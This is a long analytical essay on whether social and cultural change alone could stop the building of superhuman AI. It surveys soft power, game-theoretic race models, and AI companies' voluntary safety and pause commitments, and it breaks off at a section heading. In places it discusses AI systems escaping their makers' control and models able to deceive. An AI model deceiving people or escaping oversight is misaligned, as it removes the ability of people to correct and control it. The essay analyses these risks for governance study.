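# Whether social, political and cultural change can be enough to prevent superscale AI

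## The question and its terms

Superscale AI is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability at most tasks and takes very large resources to build. Some of the world's largest companies are working towards it, while prominent AI researchers warn that it could lead to human extinction. Some people who take the warning seriously hope that social, political and cultural change can prevent it, because nobody would build such systems if enough people came to see doing so as wrong. Others reply that such change is too slow or too weak to restrain competing companies and states. The two sides disagree about the facts and also about what the hopeful claim means.

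The debate goes back to *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might copy themselves and get out of control. Others had proposed building defensive shields or escaping into space, but Joy thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop, and that people who fled into space might take their troubles with them. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

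Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. He thought the United States had done so for its own safety rather than from conscience, since such weapons would take an enormous effort to create but very little to copy. His own proposal relied only partly on conscience. He wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle even if they would suffer greatly for it. He also wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, at physical sites and online, so that parties to an agreement could check that others were keeping it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

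Joy assumed that the new technologies would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials. This has not held for the strongest AI systems. As Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human*, developers create them through massive computations on specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. This helps anyone who wants to stop such systems, and it is why the resources belong in the definition of superscale AI. If a student could train such a system on a laptop, millions of people would have to refrain from doing so.

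### What counts as superscale AI

"Superscale AI" is not a standard term. Most writers speak of superintelligence or AGI (artificial general intelligence), and their definitions differ. Time's *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks. Aguirre defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. He uses "superintelligence" for AI well beyond that level, which could run hundreds of times faster than people and supplant whole companies or nations.

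*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a statistical test. Sort tasks into families. For each family $F$, compare the AI's average score $q_A$ with the average score $q_H$ of a group of human experts (or of the best automated system) working under the same constraints, and compute

$$m(F) = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{|F|}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences and $|F|$ is the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in that family if $m$ reaches a set threshold, for instance 2. Superintelligence requires this in every family tested, along with accelerating self-improvement and near-maximal scores for coordination and for acting in the physical world.

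The formula is exact, but it measures confidence that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average lead of one point clears the threshold once the family has 400 tasks. A system could therefore pass this part of the test while being only slightly better than the experts and far from able to supplant nations. The choice of definition also matters politically, because a society that banned AGI in Aguirre's sense would have to act sooner and give up more than one that banned only what he calls superintelligence. A voter might well support one ban and oppose the other.

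### Soft power, and why it is indirect

The concept of soft power comes from the political scientist Joseph Nye. His *Countering the Authoritarian Challenge* defines power as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants. One can do this by threatening them, by paying them, or by soft power, which means attracting and persuading them to want those outcomes too. Nye wrote mostly about countries, whose soft power he traces to their culture, political values and foreign policies, but he also applied the idea to companies and to activists who attack a company's brand to change its practices. A campaign against superscale AI would need this broader version, since it may have to win over engineers and investors before it reaches diplomats.

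A company that violates a norm, a shared expectation about proper conduct, may lose reputation, staff or customers, and such a loss is called a social sanction. This is soft power even when the company loses money, because the customers choose to leave. Legal penalties, inspections, control of hardware, economic sanctions and force are hard measures. An ethics board that publishes its opinions uses soft power because it works by persuasion, while a regulator that can impose fines has hard power.

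Soft power works indirectly. A film, a sermon or a protest changes what people believe and value. Those people then decide differently about where to work, what to fund and whom to vote for, and institutions adjust to them. Along the way, a board or a government may decide against building superscale AI, even though no one has removed a chip or locked a laboratory. Aguirre, by contrast, proposes hard caps on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, with security features in the chips themselves to help enforce the caps. Such a cap binds even a developer who thinks the worry is unfounded. A norm affects that developer only through other people, and it may have no effect if enough staff, money and customers remain.

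Indirect influence can still be effective. A company that has decided not to build superscale AI is as harmless as one without chips, for as long as the decision lasts. Nye, who coined the concept of soft power, gives the example of the Berlin Wall, which people brought down with hammers and bulldozers after Western ideas had been crossing the Iron Curtain for decades. He concedes that soft power usually takes longer to show results and is "rarely sufficient" alone. He was generalising about world politics, and "rarely" leaves room for exceptions, so his remark cannot settle the case of AI.

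Soft power is available to AI developers as well as to people who urge caution, so cultural change could make superscale AI more likely. Duck of Minerva's *What's the Matter with Soft Power?* quotes Nye as insisting that the concept is not normative and that bad people, including Osama bin Laden, can wield soft power too. AI developers have a good deal of it. Aguirre notes that those pursuing superintelligence often promise to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. Such promises attract staff, investors and governments.

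### What "enough" would mean

Preventing a technology is different from delaying it. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it, and treats delay as a separate strategy. In practice the two overlap. Many people who want to halt advanced AI want the halt to last until someone can show how to keep it under control, and Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems. For such a halt, prevention means that nobody builds superscale AI for as long as the halt is supposed to last. A five-year delay might be very valuable, particularly if governments used it to set up inspections, but a norm that broke down after five years would not by itself have prevented superscale AI.

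Sufficiency is also different from two weaker claims, necessity and helpfulness. Social change is sufficient if it would prevent superscale AI without other measures, necessary if no other measures would work without it, and merely helpful if it improves the odds. Aguirre claims necessity when he calls political and social will the key missing ingredient, because he also asks for compute caps, strict liability and regulation. Nye claims helpfulness when he describes soft power as a force multiplier. A reader can accept both claims and still deny that social change is sufficient.

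Social, political and cultural change should count as enough if it makes it unlikely that anyone will build superscale AI, and keeps it unlikely. Requiring certainty would rule out every method of prevention, since even a treaty with inspectors can fail.

The claim still has two readings, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between them. On the narrow reading, soft power must prevent superscale AI without hard measures. Suppose people nearly everywhere come to regard building superhuman AI as shameful. No law forbids it, but engineers turn down the work, banks refuse the loans, and a chief executive who proposed such a project would have to resign. If this taboo is what keeps superscale AI from existing, soft power has prevented it on the narrow reading. On the wide reading, soft power also counts as preventing superscale AI if it brings about the hard measures that stop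 it. For example, the same taboo might lead voters to demand a treaty, governments to sign and ratify it, and inspectors to visit data centres and count chips under threat of penalties.

The wide reading is much easier to defend, but it risks becoming trivial. Nearly every law in a democracy begins with persuasion, so one could credit even speed limits to soft power. To avoid triviality, a defender of the wide reading has to show that a change in attitudes would lead to enforced rules in enough countries and early enough. Joy's relinquishment, which includes an oath and a verification regime, fits the wide reading.

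### The argument against sufficiency

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Superscale AI stays unbuilt only if every capable actor abstains, a capable actor being a company or state that could build it if it chose to.
2. For at least one capable actor, the gain from building exceeds any social sanction.
3. Public pressure seldom becomes binding law, and seldom crosses borders.
4. Norms and institutions change more slowly than AI does.
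5. Comparable technologies were stopped only where something besides norms did the work.

The conclusion is that social, political and cultural change is not sufficient to prevent superscale AI.

If the first two premises are true, the narrow reading is false, because some actor will find building worthwhile despite the disapproval, and one builder is enough for prevention to fail. These premises don't refute the wide reading, because a treaty with penalties adds a deterrent that disapproval lacks. The argument against the wide reading depends on premises 3 and 4, that the treaty will probably not come, or will come after the point of no return, when governments could no longer stop development even if they wished to. Premise 5 is historical support for the case against the narrow reading. It does little to weaken the wide reading, since the "something besides norms" may itself have been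 the product of a norm.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but its force depends on how many actors there are. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) adds the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. The Chinese companies' prospects have since worsened. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that their models may fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The American and Chinese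 governments also belong on the list as possible builders or sponsors, although public rankings cover only companies. Some of the ten companies may never come near superscale AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the ten companies has a 90% chance of abstaining, independently of the others. The chance that all ten abstain is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Real companies watch one another, so a norm that persuades one will tend to persuade others, and the true chance could be much higher. If the leaders abstained, the companies in second place would also slow down, to the extent that they progress by distilling the leaders' models. But Maas reports a common worry that persuading some developers to hold back only lets less scrupulous ones take the lead. Which effect is stronger is partly a question for game theory.

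Abstaining also has to mean actually holding back, not just agreeing that somebody should. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly endorsed slowing the AI race. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* sets those endorsements beside the products that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google went on to release in early October.

Premise 2 depends on what actors expect to gain from superscale AI, and persuasion can change those expectations. The premise looks strong on the usual account of the gains. Aguirre describes companies that hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by automating labour, and governments that privately expect a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Lost customers and bad press are small by comparison. But Aguirre himself thinks the builders are mistaken,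 because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it. A government that came to believe this would have no gain to weigh against the sanction. Joy describes a similar case, in which the United States gave up biological weapons after concluding that they would make it less safe. So the premise fails if persuasion can change what every capable actor thinks superscale AI is good for, which is harder than making the builders unpopular.

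The remaining three premises are generalisations. The words "seldom" and "more slowly" allow exceptions, but the "only" in premise 5 does not, so that premise is the easiest of the three to challenge. Maas lists many strategically promising technologies that states delayed or abandoned, and finds that in a few cases the motive seems to have been concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. He adds that the record probably understates restraint, since technologies that nobody built leave few traces. Yet he is not optimistic about AI. Restraint was easier in the past where a project had a long and uncertain path with nothing profitable along the way, where a single institution controlled it, or where the public disliked it, and in 2022 he judged these features weak or absent in AI. Public dislike has since become more evident, and Aguirre reports that overwhelming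 majorities want slower and more careful development. But many rival companies still control AI development, and they can sell each model they build along the way.

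## Why competitors may build despite social disapproval

A company can believe that superscale AI is dangerous and still build it because it expects a rival to do so anyway. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why rivals might keep building when they would all rather stop. Whether social disapproval can stop companies in that position depends largely on which of two games they are playing.

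### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If AI is like this, a company that learns that its rival will hold back has no reason to do the same, because building gives it a chance to get ahead. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Both holding back and both building are then stable outcomes, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer that they both hold back, but each will build if it doubts that the other will hold back.

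Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, apply the distinction to norms. They think norms matter a great deal when everyone only needs to settle on the same behaviour, and that professional bodies are well placed to set them, for instance by agreeing on what researchers should publish and how companies should audit new systems. In a prisoner's dilemma, they expect firms and states to abandon a norm for the profit or power the technology could bring. Strong states or international bodies then have to apply explicit rewards and penalties.

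They say social sanctions work only if people in the field agree on what the rules are for and the drive for profit or security does not outweigh the threat of disapproval. Professional disapproval also has little effect on people who want other rewards or belong to other social circles. Their example of a norm giving way is the workers who marched for international solidarity on May Day 1914 and for the Emperor three months later. They accept that social networks have made disapproval easier to organise, but they expect it to be too weak if a technology would shift the balance of power between states or make the first firm to invent it extremely rich.

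This is a good argument for premise 2, that the gain from building exceeds any social sanction for at least one capable actor, but it does not show that the actor will build. An assurance game is a coordination problem, and in such a game a modest norm might be enough to prevent building even when the prize is very large.

### What disapproval has to outweigh

A stylised example shows how. Suppose an actor gains $G$ by building and pays a social sanction $S$. If anyone builds, catastrophe follows with probability $p$ and costs the actor $L$. If the actor abstains, a rival builds with probability $q$. Building is then worth $G - S - pL$ to the actor, and abstaining is worth $-qpL$, because the rival may bring on the catastrophe anyway. The actor abstains when

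$$S + p(1-q)L > G.$$

The second term on the left is the part of the expected loss from catastrophe that the actor can avert by not building. Suppose $G = 100$, $S = 10$ and $L = 500$. If $p = 0.05$, the left side is at most 35, so the actor builds whatever the value of $q$. If $p = 0.3$, the left side is $10 + 150(1-q)$, and the actor does not build if $q$ is below 0.4.

In the second case the gain is ten times the social sanction, which satisfies premise 2, yet the actor may still abstain. So premises 1 and 2 do not by themselves refute the narrow reading. Premise 2 must be strengthened so that, for at least one capable actor, the gain exceeds the social sanction *plus* whatever part of the catastrophe the actor thinks it could avert by abstaining. If persuasion made the actor afraid of the catastrophe, both deterrents come from soft power.

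The same numbers can produce either game. Suppose a builder takes 80 of the 100 units it gains from its rival, as when one company takes another's customers. The actor's payoffs are then as follows.

| Actor | Rival | Payoff if $p = 0.05$ | Payoff if $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Abstains | 65 | −60 |
| Abstains | Builds | −105 | −230 |
| Builds | Builds | −15 | −140 |

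At the lower risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each actor does better by building, whatever the rival does, yet both lose 15 if both build. At the higher risk, it is an assurance game, in which each actor's best choice is to do what the rival does. The threshold for $q$ is still 0.4, because the rival takes its 80 units whether or not the actor also builds.

Culture can change three of these quantities. If stigma raises $S$ from 10 to 40, the actor at $p = 0.3$ tolerates a probability of up to 0.6 that its rival builds. If warnings raise its estimate of $p$ from 0.3 to 0.5, the limit becomes 0.64. A norm that everyone knows about lowers $q$, because each actor can see that its rivals face the same disapproval. This last effect may matter most, since it can work even when the sanction is much smaller than the prize.

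The example also shows where persuasion is likely to fail. Each actor decides based on its own estimate of $p$, so a single company that puts the risk at 5% will build even if nine others are worried. Even if that company were certain that its rivals would abstain, the sanction would have to exceed 75 to stop it. $L$ is also the actor's own loss rather than humanity's, so a company that cares only about its profits can lose at most its future profits.

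### Is the race really a prisoner's dilemma?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who surveys AI experts about the technology's future, argues that people assume a prisoner's dilemma too quickly. She begins with an ordinary arms race. A side loses one unit by building weapons but takes the other's ten units if it ends up with more weapons, so each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. She then supposes that everyone loses everything if anyone builds. Nobody who understands this second game has a reason to build, even if a rival is willing to.

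Grace's intermediate case gives a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds, and otherwise the usual arms race. An actor then expects to lose 1 if it builds alone, 6 if both build, and 10 if only the rival builds. It should therefore build only if its rival does, as in an assurance game. If we vary the chance of doom, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45% and an assurance game from 45% to 90%, and above 90% nobody should build. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and human extinction is surely worse than ten times the cost of a research project. With a larger loss from extinction, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game at a much lower chance of doom. The upper boundary would stay at 90%, because once a rival builds, the actor faces the same chance of doom whether or not it builds too.

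Grace also points out that large groups coordinate without treaties. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, though many find them attractive, because it would seem odd. Some norms spread because people fear being punished for failing to punish others, so a small core of believers can sustain a widespread behaviour. The clothing example is a poor guide to AI, because people lose very little by not wearing Victorian clothes. The sand example is closer to what opponents of superscale AI need. If actors capable of building it came to believe that doing so would be bad for them even without rivals, preventing it would mostly require spreading good information.

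*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related case about states. People who want the United States to race argue that artificial superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper accepts this premise and argues that it also makes racing dangerous. A rival who saw such an advantage coming might attack data centres to prevent it. A system able to overwhelm the armies of great powers would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to work on control. Even under control, it would give a handful of people power over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners. The paper concludes that a state that cares above all about its survival should prefer that nobody builds it.

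They call the result a trust dilemma, or assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the side that trusted it gets 0. A state with these payoffs should cooperate unless it thinks the chance that the other will defect is above 8/9. In Grace's intermediate case, the threshold is 1/5. Both are assurance games, but the chance of the other side cooperating needs to be only 1/9 in the first, compared with 4/5 in the second. Knowing that the race is an assurance game is therefore not enough to tell whether a state should cooperate.

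In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it holds back, and regards any result of that as just as disastrous as losing control. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. So a government can build even when it thinks its rival will probably abstain. Public promises would not help much. Katzke and Futerman consider them a relatively weak form of commitment, since a state that breaks one risks only its credibility and other social consequences, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. They put their hopes in verification, which lowers $q$ without changing the payoffs. Verification is a hard measure, so it belongs to the wide reading.

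*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states of unequal strength would race and when they would pause. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model assumes that pausing is safe and that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, a moratorium is in each state's own interest. At lower estimates of the harm, there is a region where both would rather pause together but need to trust each other, and another where both race. There is also a region where the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are evenly matched.

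These results imply that persuasion could deter states by increasing the loss they perceive, but the increase may have to be large. In the stylised example, a 15% risk would not stop an actor that stood to lose 500, even if its rivals were sure to abstain. The loss would have to exceed 600. People who think extinction is infinitely bad will readily accept that the loss is that large, but a finance minister may not.

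*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race that has already begun, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would ruin both players. Each player expects to suffer the disaster whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when the player compares deploying AGI with waiting. When $q = 1$ in the stylised example, the term $p(1-q)L$ likewise vanishes however large $L$ is, and only a sanction greater than $G$ can stop the actor. Tan concludes that a worse disaster does not deter the players and widens the range of cases in which they deploy AGI at an expected loss. In the model, even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop them. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm and having the winner share the prize, but someone would need to enforce both remedies.

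This argument depends on treating the rival's acceleration as given. Tan contrasts the model with earlier work in which the players choose before the race starts, and in which a high enough danger does make mutual restraint stable. The companies are certainly racing now, which counts in Tan's favour, but they can still respond to one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, $q$ depends partly on the actor's own choices, and a company that cites its rivals' determination as its reason to build also gives those rivals a reason to build.

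### Trust, secrecy and a slower race

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models how trust affects whether rivals stop building. Two firms advance a technology until they stop for good, and the leader's progress creates the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Neither firm knows whether the other is rational or will never stop. If each has little trust that the other is rational, every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no firm gains by departing alone) ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both stable outcomes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

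Openness helps firms stop racing, but not every increase in openness does. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they can keep racing indefinitely, because stopping first won't lead the other to stop. Faster news lets a firm respond when its rival stops, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in transparency can therefore make immediate stopping unstable, and a further improvement can make it stable again. A norm of openness about AI progress might do little good, or even some harm, until companies followed it thoroughly.

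*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models a less drastic kind of restraint. In the model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady rate. Disaster can occur only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. If the hazard is low, the firms race in every equilibrium of the type the paper mainly studies. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with the threshold is. In between, either can be an equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms deploy their AI some time after building it in private, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before the other responds.

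In the model, firms that care only about profit can still restrain themselves, so restraint need not depend on conscience or stigma. In the intermediate range, where either outcome is stable, shared expectations might determine which one occurs, and norms can shape those expectations. But firms that pace themselves still advance as fast as safety allows. That would satisfy people who want a halt until someone can show how to keep superscale AI under control, but not those who want it never to exist.

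### Racing on safety, and punishing the reckless

In an older family of models, teams cannot abstain and decide only how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. If $e = 1$, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

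Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But it also adds a risk of $\varepsilon$ in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability $1/n$. The two effects balance when $s = \mu/(en)$, so the probability of disaster is

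$$1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu$ is less than $en$, and zero otherwise. With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. If enmity falls by half, the figures are zero and 60%.

Of these factors, enmity is the one culture can change most directly. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Halving enmity removes the danger for two teams but leaves most of it for five, so goodwill helps more when there are few competitors. They also find that information can increase the risk, which rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows how strong it is can work out when cutting corners is worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with this because it concerns knowledge of what a rival is doing,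 and a firm that can see its rival stop has a reason to stop too.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study whether competitors could police one another. They use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well instead of calculating the best one. Their model builds on the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where safe developers take precautions that reduce their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe developers skip the precautions and move faster. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. When unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast and the prize is large and near, safe conduct spreads if the risk of disaster is above 78%. Below 33%, unsafe conduct spreads and leaves players better off on average. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads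 even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe.

Han and colleagues then add players who behave safely and punish an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate. Punishing slows down both the rival and the punisher. If the punishers can bring the rival to a standstill, safe conduct wins throughout the middle range, even when punishing slows them as much as it slows the rival. Weaker punishment protects only part of the range. When the risk is low, very efficient punishment suppresses fast development that would have been worth having. If nobody knows how large the risk is, Han and colleagues consider it safer to reward careful developers.

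This supports the idea that peers can enforce a norm, but only if their sanctions significantly set back a developer that breaks it. A refusal by engineers to work for a reckless company would slow it down, while a hostile newspaper article might not. Restraint is also easier in the model than in reality, because the model's disaster harms only the unsafe developer. If that were true of superscale AI, an actor could avoid its entire expected loss by abstaining. The condition for abstaining in the stylised example would become $S + pL > G$, and at $p = 0.3$ the actor would abstain whatever its rivals did. In a shared catastrophe, an actor that abstains can still be harmed by a rival's system.

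### Ten actors over five years

Premise 1 requires every capable actor to keep abstaining. Suppose each of ten actors has a 95% chance of abstaining each year, independently of the others. The probability that all ten abstain is $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60, for one year and $0.95^{50}$, or 0.08, for five years. For three actors, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.46. Even a norm this strong would probably fail within five years if ten companies could build, and would be slightly more likely than not to fail if only three could.

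Each of the ten actors can make the same calculation about the other nine. The chance that at least one of them builds within a year is 0.37, which in the stylised example with $p = 0.3$ is just low enough for the actor to abstain. Over five years the chance is 0.90, and an actor who looks that far ahead will build. Having many competitors therefore creates more chances for a lapse and also weakens each competitor's reason to hold back.

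But real companies do not decide independently. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance that they all abstain would be the same as for a single company, 0.95 for one year and 0.77 for five. The real five-year chance is presumably between 0.08 and 0.77, which is too wide a range to support a conclusion.

An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests how competitors might influence one another. Participants were put in pairs and chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.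 The main analysis covered 338 participants.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. But players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the evidence is tentative, and playing a game in a study is not much like running an AI company. Still, the results count against treating the actors as independent. They also suggest that a campaign might achieve more by convincing companies that their rivals will hold back than by raising an estimate of danger that is already high.

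Imitation can spread a norm from one company to the next, but it also means that one company's lapse may set off others. Superscale AI takes large resources and probably years of work, so a first lapse need not end the norm if the other companies keep to it and press the defector to return. If they respond as the players did, they will start building too. A company may also do the opposite of what its competitor does, as in the case that Roussel and colleagues describe, where the leader's pause tempts the laggard to race.

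### Making competition weaker

All these arguments are about whether norms can survive the competition, which they take as given. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) proposes changing the competition itself. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist, imagines that engineers can give a superintelligence the goals they intend, and that markets operate with almost no political limits. Firms grow by reinvesting their earnings, so competition favours those that lose the least to wages, dividends and taxes. In time, firms that paid their owners nothing and replaced their managers with machines would outcompete the rest.

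If this is right, the rich are mistaken about their interests. Pueyo notes that they can buy protection from pollution or poverty, but not from an economy that does not need owners or executives. Social movements could therefore try to win over members of the elite, and a few converts might lead to many more. In the stylised example, a chief executive who agreed with Pueyo would expect a much smaller $G$, perhaps a negative one, and would have less reason to build, whatever the number of rivals.

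Pueyo's remedy is degrowth, which means deliberately shrinking the economy and sharing its output more equally. One tool is a "common good balance sheet", which scores firms on their social and environmental conduct so that customers, investors and governments can favour the better ones. Pueyo suggests adding an indicator of how dangerous a firm's software is. As values changed, fewer people would want to develop harmful AI, and the friends and colleagues of those who still did would be more likely to notice and interfere. Less competitive pressure would also slow innovation, making it easier to manage.

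This would do more than a stigma on one product, because it would reduce the reward for winning as well as increase the penalty for trying. It is also far harder to achieve, because a firm that gave up growth while its rivals did not would lose ground to them, which is the original problem on a larger scale. Pueyo acknowledges that globalisation makes it increasingly difficult to take power back from markets, and wants to begin by reforming international integration so that democracies control markets instead of competing in them. The change would also have to come before a possible point of no return, which Pueyo thinks could arrive well before superintelligence.

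## Voluntary restraint by AI companies and researchers

AI developers had an early chance to agree on a pause in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

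No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later said outperformed GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But OpenAI had just finished GPT-4, and Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, so he was probably describing a plan he already had.

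Competition is the obvious reason developers ignored the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but they may also have thought the danger was remote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other developers agreed, they might have ignored the letter even without rivals. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a norm can do once developers accept that their work is dangerous, as many did by 2026.

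### Promises to test, disclose and pause

Seven AI companies agreed on eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. The commitments included outside testing, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

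A company that guards its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit under this method, so the scores may understate what companies do. The scores also have little to do with restraint, since none of the eight commitments is a promise to refrain from building anything, and one is a promise to develop advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published afterwards against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the companies generally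 failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Outsiders would find it hard to show that a company had broken such a vague promise, which makes it hard to enforce through social disapproval.

Companies have also loosened their promises to pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop on its own. It now separates the steps it will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and its promise to delay development applies mainly when it has a clear lead. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI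 reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A promise that depends on rivals' behaviour need not be weaker for it. In early June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or suspend development, and expected to slow down or pause itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (NDTV, *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The company argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Such a promise fits an assurance game, and it gains force as more companies make it. OpenAI's clause is instead triggered by a rival's carelessness. If all ten capable companies adopted such clauses,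 one careless company would give the others grounds to relax, and their standards could drift down towards those of the least careful.

### The slowdown campaign of 2026

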